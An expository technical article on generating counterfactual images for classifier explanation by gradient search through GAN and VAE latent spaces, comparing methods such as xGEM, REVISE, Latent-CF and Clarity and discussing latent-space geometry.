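# Counterfactual images by latent-space traversal with GANs and conditional VAEs

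## Classifiers, generative models and counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a picture that an image classifier assigns to a different class from the original. It helps explain the classifier's decision by example. If the classifier labels a portrait "not smiling", a slightly different portrait of the same person that it labels "smiling" shows one change that would have been enough to alter the result. Since about 2017, researchers have made such images with generative models, neural networks that turn a short list of numbers (a latent code) into a realistic picture. These are mostly generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs). Researchers find a code that approximately reproduces the original picture, then move it step by step through the latent space (the space of possible codes) until the classifier's prediction changes. The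 resulting series of pictures is called a latent traversal.

### What the classifier computes

A smile classifier takes a photograph x, in practice a long vector of pixel values, and returns the probability that the person in it is smiling. The network first computes an unbounded score, the logit s(x), and then squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic sigmoid function:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x)))

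A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 to about 88%, and a logit of 5 to 99.3%. The decision boundary is the set of images at which the prediction switches, which here are those with a logit of 0. A classifier with many classes has one logit for each, and the boundary between two classes is where their logits tie for the highest. Between logits of 5 and 10, the probability rises by less than one percentage point, so a search that follows the probability gets almost no signal from a confidently classified face, even though the logit still changes.

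The classifier under examination is the target classifier, written f. Its training is over and its weights stay fixed. Only the image changes.

Many of the experiments on faces use CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people with labels for 40 attributes, according to the University of Central Florida page on *CelebA*. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced the dataset. The labels are yes-or-no judgements such as "smiling", "young" or "wavy hair", and for many attributes one label is much more common than the other. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, trained a separate network for each attribute and reached a mean test error of 9.20%. Always guessing the more common label gave a mean error of 19.96%, so an attribute classifier with 80% accuracy may do no better than that.

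### The counterfactual problem

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the problem the form that most later work adapts. Their subject was automated decisions about people under European data-protection law, and they wanted explanations that a person could use without understanding the model's internal logic. Given an input x and a desired output y′, they look for a new input x′ that solves

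min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a classifier loss, which is small when the prediction for x′ is close to the target, say a 0.9 probability of smiling. The second is a distance, which keeps x′ near the original. In practice, one solves for x′ with a modest λ. If the prediction is not close enough to y′, one raises λ and solves again. Any optimizer that can train the classifier will work, because the procedure is the same as training except that it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a set of them.

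Here λ multiplies the classifier loss, so a larger λ gives more weight to reaching the new class. Many later papers apply λ to the distance term instead, so that increasing it penalises departures from the original more heavily.

The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactual is found. Wachter and colleagues recommend summing the absolute changes, each divided by how much that variable typically varies in the data, since this tends to change a few variables and leave the others alone. In their example, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race, with 0 for white and 1 for black. Using plain squared distance instead, they looked for the smallest changes that would raise one student's below-average prediction to average. The solution barely changed the grades and set race to −1.0. A variant that kept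 race at a permitted value returned a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. Both solutions produce the desired prediction, but neither describes a possible student.

If a counterfactual changes a person's race, the prediction for that person depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not rule out such dependence, because it shows only one of the ways the prediction could have changed.

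### Why changing the pixels fails

On images, the same minimization usually returns a picture that looks identical to the original. Such a picture is called an adversarial example, an input with a tiny, deliberately chosen perturbation that changes the classifier's output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had found such examples four years earlier while solving nearly the same problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation r that gives x + r a chosen label, by minimizing a weighted size of r plus the classifier's loss for that label, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1. They succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known object classifier, labeled a range of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

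The direction of such a perturbation matters far more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this using a linear model, in which the logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value shifts by a small amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, every shift raises the logit. The total change is ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of values. This total grows with n, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. A CelebA photograph of 178 by 218 pixels in three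 colours has 116,412 values. With weights averaging 0.01 (a made-up figure) and an ε of 0.007, the logit rises by about 8, enough to raise the probability of a smile from 2% to 98%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and their one-step attack based on this idea worked on a wide variety of models.

They also ran the attack on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, where the calculation is exact. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation came directly from the classifier's weights, but it looked unrelated to 3s or 7s to a human observer.

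I̶t̶ is tempting to call such a result a failed counterfactual, but mathematically nothing has failed.

The perturbed picture is very close to the original and has the other label, but it is useless as an explanation because a person comparing the two sees the same unsmiling face.

Face classifiers have the same weakness, but its extent varies by attribute. Rozsa and colleagues changed a network's label for a portrait from young to old with a perturbation that they had to magnify 50 times to make visible. They could flip the "young" and "big nose" labels for most of the images they tried, but could not flip "wavy hair" or "wearing necklace" for any. Each of their two methods searches along a single direction, so a more thorough search might still fool those networks. The problem persists, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports.

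A better distance function does not help much. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a penalty on the number of changed pixels would rule out even a simple change in lighting, which alters every pixel. Adding a smile poses the same problem on a smaller scale, since it moves the lips, cheeks and eyelids together.

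Wachter and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty, writing that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They wrote that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original. They thought that counterfactuals for images would first require a better way to characterize the space of real images.

Generative models supplied one. The working assumption is that realistic images occupy a thin region of image space, the data manifold, and that the images a trained generator G can produce (its range) approximate that region. The search then runs over codes z instead of pixels:

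min over z:  loss(f(G(z)), y′) + weight · d(x, G(z))

Every candidate is now an image the generator can produce, which should mostly exclude faint patterns of pixel noise. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with data points on a parabola, where the adversarial search leaves the curve and the search over codes moves along it. The search space is also much smaller. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 200,000 values, while a code for StyleGAN, a widely used face generator, has 512.

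Goldwasser and Hooker took a handwritten 6 that a classifier had labelled 0 and changed its 64-number code in steps until the classifier labelled it 6. As the code changed, the stroke at the top left of the digit visibly lengthened. However, the search finds only the nearest change within the generator's range, so if the generator cannot produce a feature, the search cannot show that the classifier relies on it.

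### How GANs and VAEs learn to make images

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G receives a code z, drawn at random from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and produces an image. The discriminator D receives an image and returns the probability that it came from the real dataset. Training alternates between them. The discriminator's weights change so as to increase

average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes

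and the generator's weights change so as to decrease the second term, which means producing images to which D gives a high probability of being real. This is the adversarial loss. (The word has nothing to do with adversarial examples here; it refers to the contest between the two networks.) Nobody specifies what a realistic face looks like. The discriminator learns whatever still separates the generator's faces from real ones, and its gradient shows how to change the generator to remove that difference.

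This procedure uses real photographs only as input to the discriminator. It never requires the code of a particular photograph, so a standard GAN has no encoder, the network that would map an image back to a code. Editing a real face therefore means adding an encoder or searching for a suitable code by optimization.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE, which does need an encoder. Its generator, usually called the decoder, learns by making the training images probable. To do that for a given image one has to know which codes could have produced it, and the exact calculation involves an integral over all possible codes, which is out of reach for a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore trained a second network to approximate the answer. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of the code.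 Training draws a code z = μ + σ · ε, with ε random Gaussian noise, decodes it, and adjusts both networks to reduce a sum of two terms:

‖x − G(z)‖² / (2c²) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the image and its decoded copy, scaled by a constant c. It takes this form when the decoder's output is the centre of a Gaussian distribution over pixel values. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(z|x), is from the standard Gaussian p(z). For each coordinate it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. The second term packs the codes, which could otherwise be scattered anywhere, into one smooth region. Traversal depends on this because a code between those of two training images then also tends to decode into a sensible image.

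The same packing makes VAE images blurry. Because σ is not zero, the codes of different images overlap, and one code may stand for several images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that, under squared error, the best output for a code is the average of all the images that could have led to it. Averaging a few faces whose hair falls a few pixels apart smears the strands. GAN training doesn't favor such averages, since a discriminator can easily learn that real photographs are not smeared, but GANs have other faults, including unstable training and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a limited variety of images.

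Researchers have built sharper VAEs, such as PixelVAE, whose decoder predicts each pixel from the code and the pixels before it (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). But if a decoder is powerful enough to model the images well without the code, training may leave the code with no influence on the output. Moving through the latent space then changes nothing, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* notes.

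Comparisons between methods often use two measures. To compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), researchers extract features from real and generated images with the Inception network, a standard image classifier, and fit a Gaussian distribution to each set of features. The FID is the distance between the two distributions, and lower values are better. Face-verification accuracy is the percentage of counterfactual faces that a separate face-recognition network matches to the person in the original photograph. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would score very well on both measures, so they mean little without the share of images whose predicted class changed.

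### Where the idea came from

Researchers first used generators to examine classifiers by asking what a single unit inside a network responds to. Activation maximization synthesizes an image that makes the unit's output as large as possible. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) moved the search for this image into the code space of a generator. They trained the generator to reconstruct images from 4,096 features computed by CaffeNet, an object classifier, and then searched for the features whose image most strongly activated a chosen unit. When the unit was the output for one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the image showed what the classifier associates with that category. These images were much better than those found by searching over pixels directly, according to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via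 Feature Visualization* (2019).

This already includes most of what a counterfactual search needs. It lacks a starting photograph and a term that keeps the result close to that photograph, so it can show what a strongly "smiling" image looks like but not what would have to change in a particular face.

*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) added a given image as the starting point for the search. Its method trains a generator together with an inverter, a network that maps an image to a code, and uses the inverter to encode the input. It then samples random codes in a thin shell around the input's code and runs the classifier on the decoded images. If no prediction differs from the original, it widens the radius and samples again. Otherwise, it returns the image with a changed prediction whose code is closest to the input's. The aim was to find natural-looking inputs that the classifier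 gets wrong, but the procedure amounts to a counterfactual search. It uses only the classifier's predictions but requires many random trials. A year later, Joshi and colleagues replaced the random sampling with the classifier's gradient.

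## Searching for a latent code with the classifier's gradient

Random sampling takes more computation as codes get longer, because most random directions barely affect the prediction, whereas a gradient gives a useful direction at every step. Joshi and colleagues call their method xGEM, and most later gradient searches change one or two of its parts.

### The xGEM procedure

xGEM uses three trained networks and changes none of them: the target classifier f, a generator G and an encoder E. In the experiments, G and E are the two halves of a VAE, though a GAN with an encoder would also work. For an image x and a target label y′, the search runs as follows.

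1. Encode the image to get a starting code, z = E(x).
2. Decode the code and compute d(x, G(z)) + λ · ℓ(f(G(z)), y′). Here d is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the decoded image is from the original, and ℓ is the classifier's training loss, computed as if y′ were the correct label. The fixed number λ sets the weight of the classifier loss.
3. Change the code slightly in the direction that lowers this sum.
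4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier assigns y′ to the decoded image. That image is the counterfactual.

Anyone implementing xGEM from the paper should change one sign. The printed algorithm adds the gradient to the code, with a positive step size η, although the paper defines the counterfactual as the image that minimizes the sum. Adding the gradient makes the sum larger. The update has to subtract it:

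z ← z − η · ∇z [ d(x, G(z)) + λ · ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) ]

The stopping rule also doesn't quite match the definition. For a fixed λ, the minimum of the sum may lie short of the decision boundary if λ is small, or well beyond it if λ is large. The search returns the first image on its path with the new label, and that image also depends on the starting point and step size.

### What the gradient measures

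The gradient in step 3 comes from the chain rule. If an image has n pixel values and a code has k numbers, the generator's Jacobian J(z) is a matrix with n rows and k columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which pixel value i changes as code number j increases, so column j describes how the whole image changes when that number increases slightly. The change might be a recognizable one, such as a mouth opening, but in real generators a column rarely corresponds to a single recognizable change.

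Let g be the gradient of the classifier loss with respect to the pixels of the decoded image. If the code moves by a small amount δ, the image moves by about J(z)δ and the loss changes by about gᵀJ(z)δ. This is the same number as (J(z)ᵀg)ᵀδ, so the gradient with respect to the code is

∇z ℓ = J(z)ᵀ g

Each of the k components of the gradient with respect to z is the dot product of g with one column of the Jacobian. If increasing the seventh number in the code opens the mouth, the seventh component is the rate at which opening the mouth changes the classifier loss. Similarly, when the distance term d is half the squared pixel distance, its gradient is J(z)ᵀ(G(z) − x), and descending it pulls the code back towards the original picture.

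The formula also explains why the search ignores some adversarial noise. The gradient g has a part that some combination of the columns of J(z) can produce and a part perpendicular to all of them. Multiplying by J(z)ᵀ turns the perpendicular part into zero, so pixel changes that the generator cannot make with a small step in z do not influence the search. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Mining and Analyzing Astronomical Data* (Theobald, 2023) shows this filtering in a search that turned a handwritten 0 into a 9. Halfway along the path, where the gradient was steepest, the decoder filtered out much of the noise scattered around the digit. The same pixels were affected throughout the search. The filtering does not remove misleading changes that the generator can make.

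In practice nobody computes the Jacobian itself, which would have about 100 million entries for a 256 by 256 colour image and a code of 512 numbers. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, gives the product J(z)ᵀg directly in one backward pass through the classifier and then the generator.

The search therefore needs g, which requires either the classifier's weights or a system that returns gradients with respect to the image. It doesn't need the classifier's training data or any knowledge of what its inner layers represent. These papers often use the term "black box" loosely to describe the classifier. If a classifier returns only probabilities, one can estimate the gradient by nudging each code number in turn. That takes 101 queries per step for a code of 100 numbers, compared with 785 for the pixels of a 28-by-28 image. If it returns only labels, a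 small nudge almost never changes the output, so random search is more practical.

### A worked example on a parabola

In this invented example, the code is a single number z and the generator is G(z) = (z, z²), so an "image" has two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and the generator's range is a parabola. The classifier's score is 2x₁ + x₂ − 3, and the target class has positive scores. The search has no distance term and follows the slope of the score uphill.

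The Jacobian has one column, (1, 2z), and the score's gradient in the plane is (2, 1) everywhere. Their dot product gives the slope along the code:

(1, 2z) · (2, 1) = 2 + 2z

Substituting the generator into the score gives the same answer. The score along the curve is z² + 2z − 3 = (z + 3)(z − 1), whose derivative is 2z + 2. The curve crosses the decision boundary at z = 1 and z = −3.

The search starts at z = 0, where the score is −3 and the slope is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the code moves to 0.2, 0.44, 0.73 and 1.07, crossing the boundary on the fourth step. With very small steps, the search ends at z = 1, which is the point (1, 1). The nearest boundary point in the whole plane is (1.2, 0.6), but it is off the curve, because a point on the parabola with x₁ = 1.2 must have x₂ = 1.44. A search over pixels would return it anyway. In this case, the boundary point on the curve is only slightly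 farther from the start, at a distance of 1.41 instead of 1.34.

From z = −1 the search never moves. The score there is −4, and its gradient in the plane is as long as anywhere else, but the parabola runs exactly parallel to the decision boundary at that point. The slope along the code is zero even though there is a crossing on either side. (With xGEM's printed plus sign, a search with small steps would end up stuck here from any starting point.)

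From z = −2 the slope is −2, so the code decreases and the search ends at z = −3, the point (−3, 9). This is the nearer crossing in the latent space, one unit away instead of three, but the farther one in the plane, where the starting point (−2, 4) lies 5.1 from (−3, 9) and 4.2 from (1, 1). Because x₁ has a positive weight in the score, lowering it from −2 to −3 reduces the score by 2. The score still rises overall because the parabola ties x₁ to x₂, which increases by 5. A reader who looked only at the change in x₁ might wrongly conclude that lower values of x₁ favour the target class.

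### Paths through other classes

Joshi and colleagues tried xGEM on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a VAE whose code has 100 numbers and a classifier with ten classes. One search started from a 5 and had 7 as its target. The classifier's label changed from 5 to 8 before it changed to 7, although the images in between already looked like 7s to a human. In another, from 1 towards 2, a slight smudge on the 1 was enough to change the label to 8. A third, from 7 towards 6, passed through an image that looked like a 0 but that the classifier labelled 6.

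The intermediate images in the first search show a region where the classifier and a human reader disagree, which the final 7 alone would not have revealed. With only three example paths and a VAE that blurs its images, it is hard to say how often the classifier would make such mistakes on real digits. The result also depends on the stopping rule. Stopping at any new label would have returned an 8, which helps explain why the image is a 5 rather than any other digit, while stopping at 7 addresses only why it is a 5 rather than a 7.

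A path can also cross another class because of the way the generator arranges its codes. In *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019) ran a similar search with an off-the-shelf DCGAN, whose code had only 10 numbers, and a classifier that gets 99.10% of MNIST test digits right. The image itself changed from a 9 to a 0 on its way to becoming a 2, and again on its way to becoming a 6. *LeapFactual*, by Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), gives a plausible reason why this happens. Training a generator packs the codes of all ten digits into one region without gaps, so a path between two classes often has to go through a third. The 0 that appears between the 9 and the 6 may therefore be due more to the GAN than to the classifier.

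### REVISE, Latent-CF and an off-the-shelf GAN

Later methods keep the gradient step but differ in the generator, the distance term and the stopping rule. In *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), from the group that made xGEM, present REVISE. They designed it for recourse, meaning changes that would get a person a better decision, such as an approved loan. Ideally, they would find the closest x′ that the classifier approves and whose probability density under the data is above some threshold. That density is hard to compute, so they search over a generator's codes instead. The search runs as in xGEM and works for any differentiable classifier. The main change to the formula is that λ multiplies the distance instead of the classifier loss. Both papers give λ = 0.01 for their experiments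 on CelebA faces, which include tests for bias in hair-colour classifiers. By the formulas, the classifier loss then has 1/100 of the distance's weight in xGEM but 100 times its weight in REVISE, so the printed value is not a useful guide for a new implementation.

An experiment on credit data shows that a counterfactual can be impossible even when it stays within the generator's range. For one client who was likely to default, REVISE produced a counterfactual in which the largest bill over the last six months was about 1,549 and the most recent was about 2,060. The most recent bill falls within those six months, so it cannot exceed the largest one. Joshi and colleagues point out the contradiction and suggest that optimizing the data values directly, with explicit constraints, could avoid it. Generated images can also contain impossible combinations, which are harder to spot than an arithmetical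 contradiction.

In the credit experiments with a linear classifier, the distance term made almost no difference. The group varied λ from 0.00001 to 10, and the average distance between the original and the counterfactual stayed between 3,607.4 and 3,607.9. On MNIST, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, had to keep λ at 0.001 because REVISE did not converge with higher values. The counterfactual stays near the original mainly because the search starts there and stops early.

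*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) therefore leaves out the distance term. It uses a plain autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained to reproduce images without the term that packs a VAE's codes together. The loss measures only how far the classifier's output f(G(z)) is from a chosen probability p, and the search ends once the loss falls below a tolerance. Setting p to 0.5 gives an image on the decision boundary, and a higher p gives one that the classifier assigns to the new class with more confidence.

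They tested Latent-CF on a classifier that separates 4s from 9s. Gradient descent on the pixels changed 77.5% of them, while Latent-CF changed 24.2%. Their realism measure estimates how common each pixel's brightness is among images of the target class, then averages over all pixels. Original images scored 0.137, Latent-CF 0.135 and the pixel search 0.098. Latent-CF took 1.1 seconds per image, against 0.35 for the pixel search. Prototype-CF, a more elaborate pixel method with five loss terms, matched Latent-CF on realism and changed only 16.8% of the pixels, but took 15.4 seconds. Because the realism measure scores each pixel separately, a digit could score well even if its parts are individually ordinary but don't belong together. Also, 4 and 9 are among the easiest digits to turn into each other, since closing the top of a 4 nearly makes it a 9.

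Liu and colleagues keep the distance term and try to find the right weight for each image. In their version, λ multiplies the classifier loss. To find the smallest change that still produces the target class, they suggest solving the problem repeatedly while adjusting λ by bisection, which halves the range of candidate values each time. This requires several full searches per image.

In their experiment on faces, Liu and colleagues replaced the latent code with a list of attributes, which is easier to interpret. They used AttGAN, a GAN that edits a photograph according to attributes such as hair colour, baldness or glasses, to explain a classifier that labels faces young or old. Because "young" is itself one of AttGAN's attributes, an unrestricted search would just change that one and explain nothing, so they held it fixed and searched over the other 12. For all three "young" faces they show,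 the edited version that the classifier labelled old had eyeglasses. They then checked the labels in CelebA and found glasses far more often on people labelled old, which suggests that the classifier learned the association from its training data. This check makes the finding more convincing, but three faces are a small sample. AttGAN was also trained on CelebA, so it may make a face look slightly older when it adds glasses.

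### Why the gradient can be too weak

All of these searches can stall. Writing the classifier loss as a function of the logit s shows where the signal can get lost:

∇z ℓ = (dℓ/ds) · J(z)ᵀ ∇x s

The code barely moves if changing the logit hardly affects the loss, if changing the code hardly affects the generator's output, or if the changes that the generator can make to its output hardly affect the logit. The search stalls at z = −1 on the parabola for the last reason.

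The response of the loss to the logit is the easiest to repair. Suppose the target probability is 1 and the image starts at a logit of −5, a probability of 0.7%. With the squared error (1 − p)², the derivative with respect to the logit has a magnitude of 0.013, which falls to 0.00009 at a logit of −10. With the cross-entropy loss, −log p, the magnitude is 1 − p, which is above 0.99 in both cases. Squared error on the probability, the form that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote down, is therefore a poor choice for an image that the classifier confidently assigns to the other class, and REVISE avoids this problem when it uses cross-entropy.

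The generator can also block the gradient. Cao and colleagues ran a REVISE-type search on Morpho-MNIST, a variant of MNIST made for measuring properties of digits such as slant and stroke thickness. When they built the VAE with ReLU units, the images did not change at all. A ReLU unit has zero output and zero slope for any negative input, so it passes no gradient back to the code. They therefore used leaky ReLU units, which pass some gradient back because their slope is 0.2 for negative inputs.

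Even with leaky ReLU units and up to 1,000 steps, the search reached the target digit in only about 83% of cases, compared with about 99% for the flow-based method that Cao and colleagues propose. They attribute the failures to vanishing gradients, and add that the problem is worse with many classes, because the target may be far away and behind other classes. But a badly chosen step size or a path that ends in a local minimum could also explain the 83% rate. Such searches don't always fail this often, since another group's version of REVISE, described below, reached the target every time on MNIST.

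The third problem is the shape of the classifier's output in the latent space. Theobald and colleagues moved in a straight line from the code of one digit to the code of another and recorded the probability of the second digit at each point. They repeated this with 50 classifiers trained on ordinary images. The probability typically stayed near 0, then jumped abruptly and stayed near 1. In some cases it rose and fell several times. They call the flat parts a plateau effect and attribute it to the rarity of images halfway between two digits in the training data. Because such images hardly occur, training favors a steep jump but doesn't determine exactly where the boundary lies. They add that these images take up very little of the VAE's latent space, which makes the jump even narrower.

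They describe two ways this spoils a search. The code can get stuck, as in a search from 3 towards 8 that spent more than 200 steps near a local maximum of the target probability and then returned an unrealistic digit. The code can also cross the narrow jump, which raises the probability to 0.99 and stops the search too soon. A search from 5 towards 1 ended this way with a symbol that resembles no digit, although the classifier gave it at least a 0.99 probability of being a 1. So a search over codes can still produce something close to an adversarial example, but without the pixel noise.

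The plateaus are weaker evidence than they look because the curves show probabilities. A probability can stay flat near 0 while the logit rises steadily from −15 to −5, and the cross-entropy loss would still have a usable slope there. The local maxima and premature stops better explain the failures that Theobald and colleagues document.

### Clarity and its cost

Clarity, the method that Theobald and colleagues propose, avoids these problems by changing the classifier. It keeps the VAE's encoder fixed and trains a set of small classifiers C₁ to C_M that predict the class from the code and never see the image. The search then minimizes

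average over m of ℓ(C_m(z′), y′) + λ · |z′ − z|

where z is the mean code that the encoder gives for the original image and |z′ − z| is the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates. The search stops when the average probability of the target class passes 0.99, and only then does the decoder produce an image. Neither the generator's Jacobian nor an image classifier appears in the gradient.

These classifiers gave smooth, steadily rising curves along the same straight lines between digits. One of them was enough to turn a 6 into a convincing 3, but turning the 5 into a recognisable 1 required averaging the whole set, which evens out the quirks of individual classifiers. Averaging 50 image classifiers inside REVISE, however, brought little or no improvement. Theobald and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the jumps, which leaves averaging very little room to smooth the curve.

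The drawback is that Clarity explains its own classifiers rather than the target classifier f. Theobald and colleagues state that it cannot be used to debug someone else's classifier. Its classifiers are also slightly less accurate than those trained on images, averaging 96% on MNIST against about 99%. In the shorter 2024 conference version, also titled *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues report 98% against 99%.

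A person who is free to choose the classifier might accept that tradeoff. Auditing a smile classifier that is already in use requires explaining that particular classifier, which Clarity doesn't do. The strange symbol that an image classifier labels 1 with 99% probability is ugly, but it shows a real fault in that classifier. Clarity's cleaner picture comes from a different classifier that may not share the fault.

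Much of the evidence for Clarity is visual. Theobald and colleagues chose λ by looking at the results and compared a small number of pictures. When the task was to change only the hair colour of a face, they found that REVISE changed the person's apparent gender or added makeup more often than Clarity did. They also report that Clarity is about ten times faster, because each step skips the decoder.

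In *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) later evaluated both methods as baselines for one of their own. They tested smile classification on CelebA and changes from one digit to another on MNIST. Their measures include LPIPS, which compares two images using the features of a trained neural network and is lower when the images look more alike. They also trained a normalizing flow, a model that can compute probability densities exactly, to estimate how typical each new code is of the target class.

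| | REVISE, CelebA | Clarity, CelebA | REVISE, MNIST | Clarity, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target class | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.952 | 0.244 | not given | not given |
| FID (lower is better) | 442.67 | 105.01 | not given | not given |
| L2 distance (lower is better) | 265.37 | 79.04 | 13.83 | 13.87 |
| Log density of the code (higher is better) | −1909.05 | −2210.19 | −135.67 | −134.11 |
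| Time in seconds | 4,268.71 | 10,424.38 | 0.57 | 41.13 |

The times contradict the claim about speed. REVISE was 2.4 times faster on faces and about 70 times faster on digits. Lenkiewicz and colleagues don't say whether the time for Clarity includes training its classifiers. If it does, both findings could be right, since Clarity's steps could be fast once the slow preparation is done. Someone explaining a handful of images would still wait longer for Clarity.

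On MNIST the two methods have nearly the same distance and density scores, which don't support the large difference in quality that Theobald and colleagues saw by eye. But both measures might miss a malformed digit, so the similar scores don't rule out that difference.

On faces, Clarity is far ahead on every measure of the image, but the size of the gap suggests that something went wrong with REVISE. A counterfactual should be much closer to its original than a stranger's face is. Cao and colleagues computed an LPIPS of 0.555 for randomly paired faces from another generator, while REVISE's counterfactuals scored 0.952 against their originals, which is much farther away. The two figures come from different datasets and perhaps different versions of the measure. REVISE's codes nevertheless had a higher density under the flow than Clarity's, so a code that is typical by that standard can still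 decode into a very poor picture. Lenkiewicz and colleagues use a plain autoencoder for their own method. If REVISE ran on the same one, its training did not pack the codes into a smooth region, and a few hundred gradient steps could have moved a code to where the decoder had never learned to produce a face.

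## Distance and direction in a curved latent space

A gradient search moves the latent code in steps, and steps of equal length can change the image by very different amounts. One step might shift the shading slightly, while another might turn the head. Which counterfactual is closest therefore depends on whether one measures distance between codes or between images.

### The pull-back metric

On the parabola G(z) = (z, z²) from the earlier worked example, moving the code from 0 to 1 traces an arc of length 1.48. Moving it from −2 to −3, also a change of one unit, traces an arc of length 5.10. The lengths differ because the Jacobian is (1, 2z), so a small step δ moves the point by about √(1 + 4z²) · |δ|. This is |δ| at the bottom of the curve and 4.1 times |δ| at z = −2.

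For any smooth generator, the squared distance between the images before and after a small step is about

‖G(z + δ) − G(z)‖² ≈ δᵀ J(z)ᵀJ(z) δ

The matrix M(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z) is the pull-back metric, which translates distances between images into distances between codes. It has one row and one column for each number in the code and usually varies with z. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) uses it to compute the length of any path through the latent space by adding up the lengths of its small steps under M. The shortest path between two codes under this metric is a geodesic, which is often curved.

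Distance along the curve gives another way to compare the parabola's two boundary crossings, at z = −3 and z = 1:

| | From −2 to −3 | From −2 to 1 | From −1.2 to −3 | From −1.2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between codes | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Distance along the curve | 5.10 | 6.13 | 7.78 | 3.44 |
| Straight-line distance in the plane | 5.10 | 4.24 | 7.77 | 2.24 |

Along the curve, −3 is the closer crossing from −2 but the farther one from −1.2.

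Arvanitidis and colleagues tested whether the metric gives more meaningful distances on real data. They trained VAEs on sets of three MNIST digits and clustered the codes without using the labels. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the clusters matched the true digits with an F-measure (a score of agreement, at most 100%) of 78% using ordinary latent distance and 94% using the metric. For 5, 6 and 9, the score rose from 65% to 81%.

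### The corrected step

The metric also changes which direction is steepest. Let ∇f be the gradient of the target-class score with respect to the pixels. The plain step moves the code along Jᵀ∇f, the direction in which the score rises fastest per unit of change in the code. To find the direction in which it rises fastest per unit of change in the image, one maximizes the gain (Jᵀ∇f)ᵀδ while holding δᵀMδ fixed. The solution gives the corrected update

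z ← z + η · (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ∇f

Suppose one code number turns the head and another lifts the corners of the mouth. A unit change in the first alters the image ten times as much as a unit change in the second, and the two image changes are perpendicular in pixel space. The classifier's score rises equally fast per unit of image change for both. The plain step moves the two code numbers in the proportion 10 to 1, and the generator multiplies the first by another factor of ten, so the image change is 100 parts head turn to 1 part smile. The corrected step moves them in the proportion 0.1 to 1, so the image change is equal parts head turn and smile.

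The correction also makes the search independent of the units of the code. If we rescale the latent space so that every code is a tenth as long but gives the same image, a plain step with the same η changes the image 100 times as much, while a corrected step changes it by the same amount as before.

The correction is still a local rule, though. On the parabola, it divides the slope 2 + 2z by 1 + 4z². That divisor is always positive, so the correction changes the size of the step but not its sign. A corrected search from −1.2 therefore still heads for −3, the crossing that is farther away along the curve.

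### How uneven real generators are

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, computed the metric for several GANs, including BigGAN and two versions of StyleGAN. They measured image distance with LPIPS instead of pixel differences. At each of 100 to 1,000 random codes, they computed the metric's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the latent space. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that gives the squared image change per unit step in that direction. The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. Because the image change is the square root of this value, the same small step can change the image about 300 to 100,000 times as much in one direction as in another.

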